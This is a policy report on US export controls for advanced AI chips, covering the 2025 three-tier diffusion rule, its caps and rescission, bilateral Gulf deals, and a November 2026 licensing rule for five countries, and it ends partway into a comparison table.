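# Tiered national access to AI chips and what excluded countries are owed

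## How a country controls who may buy AI chips

An export control is a law that requires government permission before certain goods, software or technology go abroad. The United States has applied such controls to the most advanced AI chips since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. China was the original target, but the rules now affect buyers in many other countries, including some on good terms with Washington. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the diffusion rule, sorted the world into three tiers of access. The government dropped it before enforcing it. A new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and put licence requirements on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and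 Brazil.

In this report, a country is excluded if the United States denies it access to AI chips, caps its access, or requires a licence that favoured countries do not need. Whether the United States owes an excluded country anything, such as an explanation, depends partly on the form of exclusion, which is often less restrictive than a ban.

### Why the chips matter

Training an advanced AI model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, using a very large body of data. This takes large clusters of advanced chips housed together in data centres, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025).

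In the diffusion rule, BIS set a threshold of 10^26 training operations, above which it would control a closed model, meaning one whose weights the developer has not published. The H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, performs at most about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. At that speed, one H100 would take about 1,600 years to reach the threshold, and 20,000 would take about a month. In practice they would take longer, because no cluster runs at peak speed throughout.

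Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, pointed out that using a trained model to answer queries may in some cases take fewer cutting-edge chips than training one. A country with limited access to chips may therefore still be able to run good models, but it will struggle to train its own at the frontier.

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs the H100 in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes it, and a finished chip can go from Taiwan to its buyer without entering the United States. US law still covers the chip through the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with US technology.

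The rule combines a test of how a chip was made with a test of where it is going. A foreign-made chip meets the product test if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or of a factory whose essential equipment is. Nearly every advanced chip meets this test. Gibson Dunn noted that most advanced chips, wherever made, still depend on some US software or technology, or on items produced with it. The October 2023 version of the destination test covered shipments to countries on certain US lists, and shipments anywhere in the world for a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The diffusion rule extended the test to all destinations worldwide. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept that worldwide scope in November 2026 when it rescinded most of the rest of the diffusion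 rule.

A chip can be subject to US law without needing a licence. For example, BIS claims authority over an H100 shipped from Taiwan to an ordinary Japanese buyer, but for now it does not require a licence for the shipment.

Gibson Dunn thought that the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS's) use of such rules had arguably far outpaced its ability to enforce them abroad. Enforcement seems less of a problem at the factory, because very few companies can make these chips and BIS has concentrated on them. In January 2025 it issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* for chip manufacturers and the companies that package and test their output. According to Morrison Foerster, these companies must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise by a recognised route. Enforcement gets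 much harder once the chips have been delivered and resold a few times. People disagree about whether rules that reach this far amount to coercion of foreigners.

### One sale, step by step

Suppose a data-centre company in Saudi Arabia ordered 1,000 H100s in early 2024. The order would have fallen under the rules in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which are still the best guide to how the system works.

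The seller begins by classifying the chip. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and advanced AI chips fall under an entry numbered 3A090. The main test is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of each operation)

The 2 is there because the industry counts one multiplication plus one addition as two operations. Datasheet speeds normally include this doubling already, so one just multiplies them by the bit length. For the H100 that gives 1,980 × 8, or about 15,800, which is more than three times the threshold of 4,800. If a chip gives different results at different bit lengths, the highest counts. Manufacturers often also advertise a faster speed for "sparse" calculations, which skip some of the zeros, but BIS uses only the dense figure.

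A designer could try to avoid the TPP limit by selling more, smaller chips. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced circuitry in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 still falls in the most restricted class if its density is 5.92 or more, which means an area of about 270 square millimetres or less. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are outside the entry as long as their TPP is below 4,800.

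The next factor is the destination, which the US regulations classify by country group. A controlled chip needs a licence to go to any country in D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile proliferation concerns) or D:5 (US arms embargoes), unless the country is also in A:5 or A:6, two lists of closer partners. China is in D:5, together with Russia, Iran, North Korea and many poorer states such as Haiti and the Central African Republic. Saudi Arabia was in D:4, so the order needed a licence.

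The seller then has to check who owns the end user, because the rules depend on ownership as well as location. If the Saudi company had a Chinese parent, it would face the stricter treatment given to Chinese buyers, even if it moved its data centre to Japan. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that this licence requirement had applied since November 2023 to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in a D:5 country or Macau. In the five countries named in November 2026, a buyer with an American parent needs no licence under the new country requirement, provided the seller files certain reports.

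The seller then applies to BIS for a licence. The application concerns a particular transaction, and the buyer's government is not normally a party to it. Some sales don't need an application because they qualify for a licence exception. For example, the 2023 rule let exporters of certain weaker chips bound for China notify BIS 25 days in advance, and BIS would then tell them whether they could use the exception.

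The rules can give officials a default decision on an application, called a presumption of approval or a presumption of denial. In 2023 BIS set a presumption of approval for most buyers in D:1 and D:4 countries, which would cover the Saudi company. It set a presumption of denial for shipments to D:5 countries and Macau, or to companies based there. A third option, case-by-case review, has no stated default.

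The Bureau of Industry and Security can change a country's licensing default without moving the country to another group. In January 2026, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) shifted certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. China, the main target of the controls, stayed in group D:5. One of the conditions is that total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States.

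A presumption of approval is still worse than needing no licence. The buyer has to wait, its supplier has to disclose the deal, and the application could be refused. Some suppliers may decide that the sale is not worth the trouble. One organisation commenting on the 2022 controls warned that firms unsure of the rules would "over-comply" and block legal trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected the charge that only a handful of experts could understand its rules, but it simplified them.

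Finally, the obligations continue after the chips are delivered. Sending them from Saudi Arabia to another country is a re-export, and passing them to a new user inside Saudi Arabia is an in-country transfer. Either may need its own licence. Until recently, the controls at this stage had a large gap. BIS had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent time on someone else's.

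The November 2026 rule narrows this gap. A licence is now required if a data centre will give companies from D:5 countries or Macau more than 12 million TPP of computing power, about that of 760 H100s. The 1,000 chips in the example would exceed this threshold. Morrison Foerster reads the rule as also applying when a data centre later changes its use, and as binding whoever holds the chips then, even if they had no part in the original purchase.

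### From China to third countries

The controls of October 2022 covered both advanced chips bound for China and the machines for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) that the controls were meant to restrict China's military modernisation and reduce its ability to violate human rights. BIS added Macau in January 2023. In October 2023 it introduced limits based on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, because it had found that some chips just outside the original limits were nearly as good for training AI as the restricted ones. It also extended the chip licence requirement, which had applied to China and Macau, to all of country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Many commenters objected that the United States was acting alone and that foreign firms would respond by designing American parts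 out of their products. BIS answered that the matter was too urgent to wait for agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate export controls, but that it would keep seeking agreement there.

The controls were extended to third countries to prevent diversion, in which controlled chips, or the use of them, pass to a buyer or country not allowed to have them. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and operating data centres outside China. It was particularly concerned about countries with commercial and research ties to Chinese AI.

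BIS used an existing list, D:4, for the chip controls, though countries had been placed on it for other reasons. A country might be in D:4 because of worries about missiles, and then have its access to AI chips restricted because of worries about China.

People in Washington also had concerns other than diversion. Winter-Levy, who interviewed officials, companies and analysts in several countries, found some who feared that a host government might steal the models stored in a data centre on its soil, or seize the building. Others valued chip exports as leverage for political or technological concessions. These motives matter for any duty to explain. A government that is told its importers are suspected of reselling chips to China can investigate and perhaps fix the problem. Officials may be less willing to put in writing that they want concessions first.

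### What might be owed, and to whom

People who say that an excluded country deserves better treatment may mean that it should be given reasons for its status. BIS gave a brief reason for the five countries it named in November 2026, an "unacceptable risk of diversion", and a government could reasonably ask what evidence supports it. They may instead mean that the country should have an appeal, in which someone with the power to change the decision reviews it. Or they may mean that it should have a path to upgrade, a set of known conditions that would bring better access once met.

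An American official could explain a country's tier fully and frankly to its foreign minister, yet the country might have no one to appeal to. A country could also work through a published checklist for moving up without ever learning why it started in the bottom tier.

Who is asking also matters. A government can negotiate with Washington and change its own customs laws, but it may have tolerated the smuggling that caused the problem. A company usually has a narrower complaint. A Malaysian data-centre operator with a spotless record now needs a licence that a nearby American-owned competitor does not, and it might want its own case reviewed whatever happens to Malaysia's. The people of the country, such as researchers who cannot get computing time, don't file applications or take part in negotiations. They may bear much of the harm from exclusion, and it is hard to hold them responsible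 for their government's conduct if it is undemocratic.

There are four main views about what the United States owes excluded countries. The first is that it owes them nothing, because a state may choose who receives its strategic technology. The second is that it owes them reasons, because the controls are a form of power over foreigners, and those who exercise power over people must justify it to them. The third is that it owes them reasons because foreigners' interests are at stake, whether or not the controls count as power over them. The fourth is that excluded countries need computing power that Washington cannot withhold more than they need explanations.

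## The 2025 AI diffusion rule and its three tiers

Under the October 2023 controls, US officials decided large chip requests one at a time, and the hard cases took months. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, got access to Nvidia chips only after it divested from Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took on Microsoft as a partner. Winter-Levy (2025) wrote in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* that negotiating this way with every country seemed far too cumbersome, so officials wanted a standard approval system.

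The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the diffusion rule on 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration ended, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. Companies never had to comply because BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The rule is still worth studying in detail because it set out which countries should get AI chips, how many, and how they could get more.

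The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began by citing intelligence assessments that AI models could support advanced military applications and powerful cyberattacks, help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, and assist mass surveillance. It also wrote that the same models could increase access to healthcare, education and food if vetted organisations ran them under secure conditions. BIS therefore accepted that countries could benefit from the technology, and presumably that they would miss some of those benefits if they could not get enough of it.

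### Who was in each tier

BIS required a licence to send the most powerful data-centre chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed the requirement by different amounts for different countries. The regulation's text, archived by AGORA as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), sorts countries using two lists. One names close partners, and the other is the existing arms-embargo list, D:5. Countries on neither list fell into the middle tier.

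Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Spain, Italy, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand.

Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the D:5 countries, including China. Little changed for them, since BIS kept its presumption of denial. Law firms did not quite agree on which countries were in this group. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) included Cyprus, an EU member, as did Gibson Dunn, but Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) left it out.

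Tier 2 covered all other countries, about 150 of them. Many, including Israel, Singapore, India and Switzerland, were on good terms with the United States. Yemen was also in Tier 2. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in Tier 1, so companies in Poland and Portugal faced limits that companies in Germany and Spain did not. Winter-Levy wrote that almost two dozen NATO states were in Tier 2, but comparing the partner list with NATO's 32 members gives 19, still more than half the alliance.

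The diffusion rule would clearly have reduced some Tier 2 countries' access to chips. Poland was not in any of the country groups that triggered the 2023 licence requirement, so an ordinary Polish company could buy as many H100s as it could afford. Under the diffusion rule, it would have needed a licence for a large order, and BIS would have counted the chips against a national cap.

### Why these eighteen

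BIS gave two reasons for choosing the partners. Gibson Dunn quotes BIS as saying that these governments had "implemented measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies". They had also built AI "ecosystems" in which firms would use advanced models to further the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. The White House fact sheet issued with the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave much the same explanation, citing "robust technology protection regimes" and ecosystems aligned with US interests.

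A government could address the first reason by tightening its customs checks, copying US export controls and prosecuting smugglers. It would have more trouble with the second, because Washington judges whether a country's AI industry serves American interests, and that judgment could change with the administration.

BIS did not turn either reason into a test that a country could apply to itself. The partner list, in Supplement No. 5 to Part 740 of the export regulations, contains only names. It does not define an adequate measure against diversion or include a procedure for governments to apply to join. The provisions that rely on the list don't include these either.

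Outsiders therefore had to infer the criteria from the lists of countries. Gibson Dunn thought the United States had placed countries in Tier 2 because it believed they had not yet adopted controls on AI chips like those in Tier 1 countries. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise inferred that the United States wanted partners whose re-export controls and enforcement mirrored its own. It also suggested reasons for particular countries' placement, such as India's history of nonalignment, Switzerland's neutrality, and a risk of diversion in eastern Europe and Southeast Asia.

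These explanations are plausible, but the Polish government could not have learned from them what to fix. France and Poland both apply the EU's common regulation on exports of sensitive goods, although each issues its own licences and can add national controls. Poland may have lacked a particular control, or US officials may have doubted that it would enforce the ones it had. Some of the 18 may also have got in for reasons that others could not copy. CSIS noted that Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are major powers in the semiconductor industry, and the United States needs their cooperation for its controls to work.

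### What each tier could buy

Tier 1 buyers could buy chips without quantity limits, though the White House exaggerated slightly when it said no restrictions applied to them. The regulation required each buyer to sign a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies based or located outside Tier 1 without permission, and not to rent them to such companies for training the most advanced closed models. Once a buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, the seller had to send the certificate to BIS.

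Tier 2 buyers had several separate allowances. Two of them were only for validated end users, companies that BIS has approved in advance to receive controlled chips without a licence for each shipment.

| Who was buying | Limit | In H100s | Did it use up the national cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company making small purchases | 26.9 million TPP a year | About 1,700 | No |
| All buyers with individual licences in one Tier 2 country | 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 | About 50,000 | Yes |
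| The same buyers, if their government had given assurances | Up to 1,580 million TPP | Up to about 100,000 | Yes |
| One approved national company in one country | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | About 40,000, rising to about 320,000 | No |
| One approved US or allied company | 7% of its own computing power in any one Tier 2 country | Depends on the company's size | No |

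Orders within the small-purchase allowance needed no licence. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer, collect a certificate from it, and notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s) or more. A corporate group could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries, because BIS counted all purchases under the ultimate parent company. According to the White House, the overwhelming majority of orders were small enough to qualify, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations.

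The diffusion rule made it easier to buy chips in some countries. A Saudi company that wanted 1,000 H100s in early 2024 needed a licence. Under the diffusion rule, the same order would have come to 15.8 million TPP, well within the yearly allowance, and the company could have bought the chips without applying for a licence. CSIS expected buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia to benefit in this way.

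Larger orders counted against the national cap. BIS would add up all the computing power it had licensed to a country since the start of 2025. It would presume approval for applications up to a total of 790 million TPP, and apply what the regulation calls a "policy of denial" beyond that. Once Switzerland had used up its cap, a Swiss hospital group placing a large order would have faced a default at least as strict as the one for a Chinese company.

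Every Tier 2 country had the same cap of 790 million TPP, whether it was India, with over 1.4 billion people, or Luxembourg, with fewer than 700,000. Sellers applied to BIS for licences with a purchase order attached, and BIS did not give the cap to governments to distribute. CSIS described access as first come, first served, so one big data-centre project could have used up most of a country's cap before its public health service had decided what to buy.

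On its web page for the rule, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS kept a table of each country's cap and how much of it sellers had used. BIS set no figures for the years after 2027, on the grounds that security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry were changing, but the regulation provided for an annual review.

The rule also restricted model weights, and Tier 2 fared worse under these limits. BIS set a presumption of denial for sending the weights of the most advanced closed models to any company based outside Tier 1, so an Indian company and a Chinese one would have faced the same default. This had little immediate effect. Winter-Levy noted that no existing model met the threshold, and BIS exempted all models with published weights. Tier 2 companies could also still use advanced models over the internet without holding the weights.

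### Why the cap bought fewer chips each generation

BIS set the cap in TPP, so converting it into chips takes one division. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

26,900,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 1,700 chips

CSIS used a slightly more exact TPP figure for the H100 and got 49,901 and 1,699 chips. It repeated the calculation for two Nvidia chips that were about to replace the H100. Its results imply a TPP of about 36,000 for the B200 and 60,000 for the GB300.

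| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips within the national cap | Chips within a company's yearly allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 50,000 | 1,700 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 22,000 | 750 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 13,200 | 450 |

The number of chips allowed is the cap divided by the TPP of one chip, so it falls as chips improve. CSIS cited an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years. On that trend, the cap would have allowed only about 6,400 leading chips by 2027, though CSIS cautioned that future generations might improve faster or slower.

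The allowance would have stayed the same in computing power, because the 13,200 GB300s have the same total TPP as the 50,000 H100s. They also take up less space. A hospital that needed a certain amount of computing in 2025 could have had the same amount in 2027, probably for less money. But a Tier 2 country would have fallen behind countries without a cap. If a company in Japan bought 50,000 H100s and later replaced them with 50,000 GB300s, its computing power would rise from 790 million to 3 billion TPP. A Tier 2 country that started level with that company would end up with about a quarter as much, unless it used one of the other allowances.

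Whether the fixed national cap mattered depends on what the country wanted the chips for. A fixed amount of computing power may be enough to run a tax office's software, but the amount needed to train a leading model keeps growing. BIS clearly understood the problem, because it raised the allowance for approved national companies every quarter until early 2027, though it did not do the same for the national cap. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS meant the company allowances to stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters needed to train the most advanced models.

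At peak speed, 50,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations, the training threshold for controlled weights, in about 12 days, and probably within a few months at a realistic speed. CSIS thought that Tier 2 countries would probably lack the computing power to train a model past that threshold, but these figures do not really support that view. The difficulty would have been getting all the chips into one cluster when every other large buyer in the country was drawing on the same cap. The approved companies could have built clusters that big, but BIS prohibited them from training controlled models outside Tier 1 without its permission.

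### Why headquarters mattered as well as location

BIS built a test of the buyer's ownership into Tier 1. If tiers had depended only on location, a Chinese company could have bought all the chips it wanted through a subsidiary in Ireland. The 2023 controls had already closed this route with a similar test.

To buy chips under the Tier 1 exemption, a company had to be located in a Tier 1 country and have both its headquarters and its ultimate parent in Tier 1. eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* shows that this wording was still in the official online code in August 2026, long after BIS had stopped enforcing the rule.

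Under the rule, three data centres on the same street in Frankfurt could be treated differently because of their owners' nationalities. One with a German owner could buy chips without a licence. One with an Indian owner could buy 1,700 H100s a year and would need a licence, or approval as a validated end user, to buy more. One with a Chinese owner would face a presumption of denial. The regulation was unclear about how officials should treat the Indian company's licence application, because it set a presumption of approval for shipments to Tier 1 countries, such as Germany, but also applied the national caps to companies based in Tier 2 countries, such as India.

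The ownership test made sense as a response to Chinese subsidiaries, but BIS applied it to companies from every Tier 2 country. An Indian operator in Germany still had India's Tier 2 status, even if it had a good record there and was subject to German law and inspections. It could change that only by becoming a validated end user or being acquired by a company from a Tier 1 country.

Because the rule took ownership into account, it helped American and allied companies and held back Indian ones. A company based in Tier 1 could apply to become a "universal" validated end user and then build data centres almost anywhere outside Tier 3. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in Tier 1 countries and could put no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States.

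For example, an American company with the equivalent of one million H100s would have had to keep 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 outside Tier 1, with no more than 70,000 in any one Tier 2 country such as Malaysia. Those 70,000 would have exceeded Malaysia's national cap, but they would not have counted against it. Under the 25% limit, a company that placed its full 7% in each of three Tier 2 countries would have had only 4% left for all the others.

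A Tier 2 country could have hosted many advanced chips, as long as American or allied companies owned them. Winter-Levy wrote that US officials wanted American cloud companies to act as gatekeepers, which would reduce the risk of chips being diverted to China. This seems a reasonable way to prevent smuggling, since Microsoft has much more to lose from breaking US law than an unknown reseller does. But a government that wanted to control its own computing power would have found Microsoft's chips a poor substitute.

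### The written routes to better access

A country in Tier 2 had a few ways to improve its position, and BIS described some of them much better than others.

If the government of a country subject to a chip cap assured the United States that it would protect the chips, BIS could add the country to a second list, in paragraph (b) of Supplement No. 5, and raise its cap by "up to 100%". The White House and Winter-Levy both described this as doubling the cap, but under the regulation doubling was the maximum, and BIS did not have to grant any particular increase. The provisions on the cap do not spell out what a government had to promise. The White House fact sheet described arrangements that would align a country's efforts on export controls, technology security and clean energy with those of the United States. Clean energy has no obvious bearing on whether chips reach China, so Washington may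 have wanted more from these agreements than security.

A country on this second list would still have been in Tier 2. Its cap would have been higher, but its companies would not have gained the Tier 1 exemption.

BIS published its list of countries that had given assurances with no countries on it. In the 25 February version of BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), paragraph (b) has only a heading. The early absence of names means little, since governments had hardly had time to sign up to a system BIS had just announced, though the UAE was also missing and, according to CSIS, had already concluded a memorandum of understanding with the United States. The list was still empty in late July, in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), by which time BIS had given up on the rule. No country ever had its cap raised, so there is no way to know how much BIS would have asked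 for or how generous it would have been.

A company could also seek approval for itself, as a "national" validated end user. This was the most valuable route on offer. By 2027 one approved company could have held 5,064 million TPP in a single country, more than six times the national cap, and several companies in the same country could each have had this much. It was also the route with the clearest conditions, which Gibson Dunn said took up more than two pages of small print in the Federal Register. Among other things, an applicant had to:

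- show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from China or other Tier 3 countries
- have no ties to military or intelligence bodies that the United States restricts
- have a credible plan for respecting human rights, or a record of doing so
- meet the security standard that the US government sets for its own most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, with an outside assessor certifying this every year
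- report its chips and its customers to BIS twice a year, and allow inspections

These conditions are demanding, but a company could at least read them and work out what it would cost to comply. Under the regulation, an unsuccessful applicant would still have been eligible for ordinary licences.

Still, a company might not have been able to get approval on its own merits. Under one part of the regulation, the United States "may" seek assurances from the government of the country where a company wants to operate. Under another, companies from Tier 2 are eligible only if their government has an arrangement with the United States. CSIS reported that applicants were "strongly encouraged" to secure such assurances first. If the stricter wording governed, a company with perfect security in a country on bad terms with the United States could not have qualified. Even an approved company could have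 lost its status if either government withdrew from the arrangement.

BIS committed to deciding applications from Tier 1 within 30 days where appropriate, and it could not add conditions beyond those in the regulation. For national approvals, however, it reserved the right to add requirements depending on the risks it saw in the location. A Brazilian company could therefore have met every published condition and still faced additional requirements.

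The last option for a Tier 2 country was to join the partner list, which would have removed the caps. BIS could have added a country at any time by amending the regulation, but it published no conditions for doing so. A Tier 2 government could have guessed from Gibson Dunn's analysis that it should copy US controls on chips and cloud computing, but it would have lost some trade with China without knowing whether the controls were enough. CSIS concluded that an upgrade within Tier 2 was possible but that Tier 1 was "off-limits". It recommended that Washington set clear requirements for moving up. If full Tier 1 status was not feasible, it suggested a new "Tier 2A" for countries that had invested heavily in data centres and agreed to enforce export controls more strictly. These countries would have had higher caps and faster approval for their companies.

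## From the rule's rescission to the five-country list of November 2026

Tier 2 governments had no way to appeal their placement in the diffusion rule. They could criticise it in public, lobby Washington, or send BIS a written comment, as any company or citizen could. According to a law firm's note, *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, BIS accepted comments until 15 May 2025, the day compliance was due to begin. BIS could still have been reading a government's comment when that country's buyers were due to start applying for licences.

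### Objections from excluded governments

The European Commission objected on 13 January 2025, the day BIS issued the rule. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, and Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, said in a joint statement that they were concerned about the limits on some member states and their companies. They called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". They added that they had already raised their concerns with the Biden administration and looked forward to working with the next one. Those earlier objections do not seem to have changed the outcome.

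The Commission had a particular reason to object, because the EU is a single market. A German company can normally move its own servers to a site in Poland without customs formalities. Under the diffusion rule, the same move would have been a re-export from Tier 1 to Tier 2 and could have needed permission from the US government.

Other governments complained or negotiated for themselves. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, criticised the decision, and the Swiss government raised it with American officials. In February 2025, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Trump agreed to draw up a roadmap for building American AI infrastructure in India, but this did not change India's tier.

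The Commission argued mainly that unlimited sales to Europe were good for the United States. It did not ask BIS to publish its criteria for Tier 1 or to create a procedure for reviewing its decisions. The economic argument was probably a sensible one to make to an incoming administration that cared a lot about American exports, but it only works for countries that buy a lot of chips. Malawi, which was also in Tier 2, could hardly have claimed to be a large economic opportunity.

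### Why BIS withdrew the rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the diffusion rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster wrote that the decision came amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies.

BIS justified the rescission by claiming that the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with new requirements. It also said the rule would have damaged US diplomatic relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them "to second-tier status".

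The last reason is about American diplomacy, not about whether those countries had been treated badly. It depends on their being annoyed, and would not have applied if they had accepted their status quietly. BIS could withdraw the rule for this reason without thinking that it had ever owed them better treatment. It did not say that it had misjudged Poland's customs controls, or that it should have heard from Switzerland before limiting Swiss purchases.

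BIS's concession that downgrading countries is bad for US diplomacy gives Malaysia only a weak argument, because officials can always decide that a restriction is worth the diplomatic harm. If BIS had conceded that countries deserve a hearing before it restricts them, Malaysia would have had a much stronger argument in November 2026.

The announcement also included no explanation of why the former Tier 2 countries had been put in that tier. Most of them probably cared more that they had regained access, at least temporarily.

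BIS said it would formalise the rescission and issue a replacement. Doing so took 18 months. According to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear during this period whether some parts of the rule still applied, particularly those that had written earlier BIS guidance into the regulations. One doubt concerned the licence requirement for Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. BIS did not clarify that requirement until 31 May 2026, as the legal note *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains.

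Some countries also had reason to think they might be singled out. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that the administration had drafted a rule to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. Ten days later, Malaysia announced that anyone exporting or transshipping advanced American AI chips would need a Malaysian permit. BIS did not issue the reported rule that year, and Malaysian officials could naturally have thought their permit had helped. But both countries were on the five-country list of November 2026.

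### Deals with one government at a time

The Trump administration turned to negotiating with individual governments, an approach the Biden administration had found too slow. Trump was in Saudi Arabia on the day BIS announced the rescission and went to the United Arab Emirates later that week.

Nvidia agreed to supply an initial 18,000 GB300 chips to Humain, a new AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The US and UAE governments announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. G42, which had earlier removed its Huawei equipment to get Nvidia chips, would build the campus.

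According to the White House, the UAE made two main commitments in return. It would bring its national security regulations closer to those of the United States, with strong protections against diversion. It would also build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Only the first commitment helps stop chips from reaching China.

Even after these deals, both countries were still in a group that needed licences, and the Commerce Department did not approve large sales to G42 and Humain until November 2025, six months after the announcements. It allowed each company to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s if it met security and reporting requirements. The UAE also got its own approval procedure.

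Still, the amounts were large by the standards of the diffusion rule. At about 60,000 TPP a chip, the approval for one company came to:

35,000 × 60,000 = 2,100 million TPP

This is more than two and a half times the 790 million TPP that the diffusion rule would have allowed all individually licensed buyers in a Tier 2 country combined over three years. Humain or G42 might have got as much by becoming a national validated end user, but only after meeting the rule's long list of published conditions.

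Direct negotiation therefore worked rather well for the two Gulf governments, which knew whom to talk to and what the Americans wanted, and could offer it. Other countries could not easily follow them. A state with a sovereign wealth fund worth hundreds of billions of dollars can match every large data centre at home with another in the United States, but most others cannot afford to. The government of Kenya, for example, also could not learn from a deal with Abu Dhabi what Washington would ask of it.

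The administration was even willing to bargain over sales to China. In December 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, an Nvidia chip about as fast as the H100 but with more memory, in exchange for 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review in January 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*, the government seems to collect the payment as a 25% tariff, which the importer pays when the chips enter the United States before going on to China. The government had justified the chip controls on national security grounds, but it accepted money as part of the terms for relaxing them.

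In early 2026, officials considered turning this bargaining into a general system. Reuters reported in March on a draft rule whose requirements varied with the size of the purchase. Small installations would have gone through a simpler review. Approval for the largest, those of 200,000 chips or more, would have depended on investment in American data centres or security guarantees from the host government.

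This would have been better than separate deals in one respect, because a government could have read the terms in advance and decided whether to accept them. But it would also have made ability to pay a formal part of the system, so a country with perfect customs controls but little capital might have been barred from the biggest purchases.

The Commerce Department withdrew the draft later in March, and the measures BIS listed when it replaced the diffusion rule in November do not include the investment requirement. Excluded countries thus faced first a detailed system that BIS never enforced, then a set of deals that few of them could match, and then a proposed investment requirement that the government dropped within weeks.

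### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS released the new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Trump left that day for the Philippines and China, where he was to meet President Xi Jinping, as The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported. Because of an executive order on terminology, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence", but it covers the same kinds of chips.

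The November 2026 rule is an interim final rule, meaning that BIS put it into force before taking comments. Anyone, including the governments of the five countries, can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS may then change the rule, but buyers need licences in the meantime.

The rule removes the diffusion rule's worldwide licence requirement and restores the narrower requirement from October 2023. An ordinary Polish or Swiss company can again buy advanced chips for its own use without a licence, and this is now written into the regulations. BIS then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list of countries to which chip exports need a licence.

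American-owned companies are exempt in these five countries, but companies from allied countries are not. A Japanese operator with a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor needs a licence, even though Japan was in Tier 1 of the diffusion rule and BIS had praised Tier 1 governments for their measures against diversion. A possible defence is that US courts can reach an American parent company more easily than a Japanese one. But the exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over foreign competitors in some of the world's fastest-growing data-centre markets.

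| | Diffusion rule (January 2025) | November 2026 rule, as BIS summarised it |
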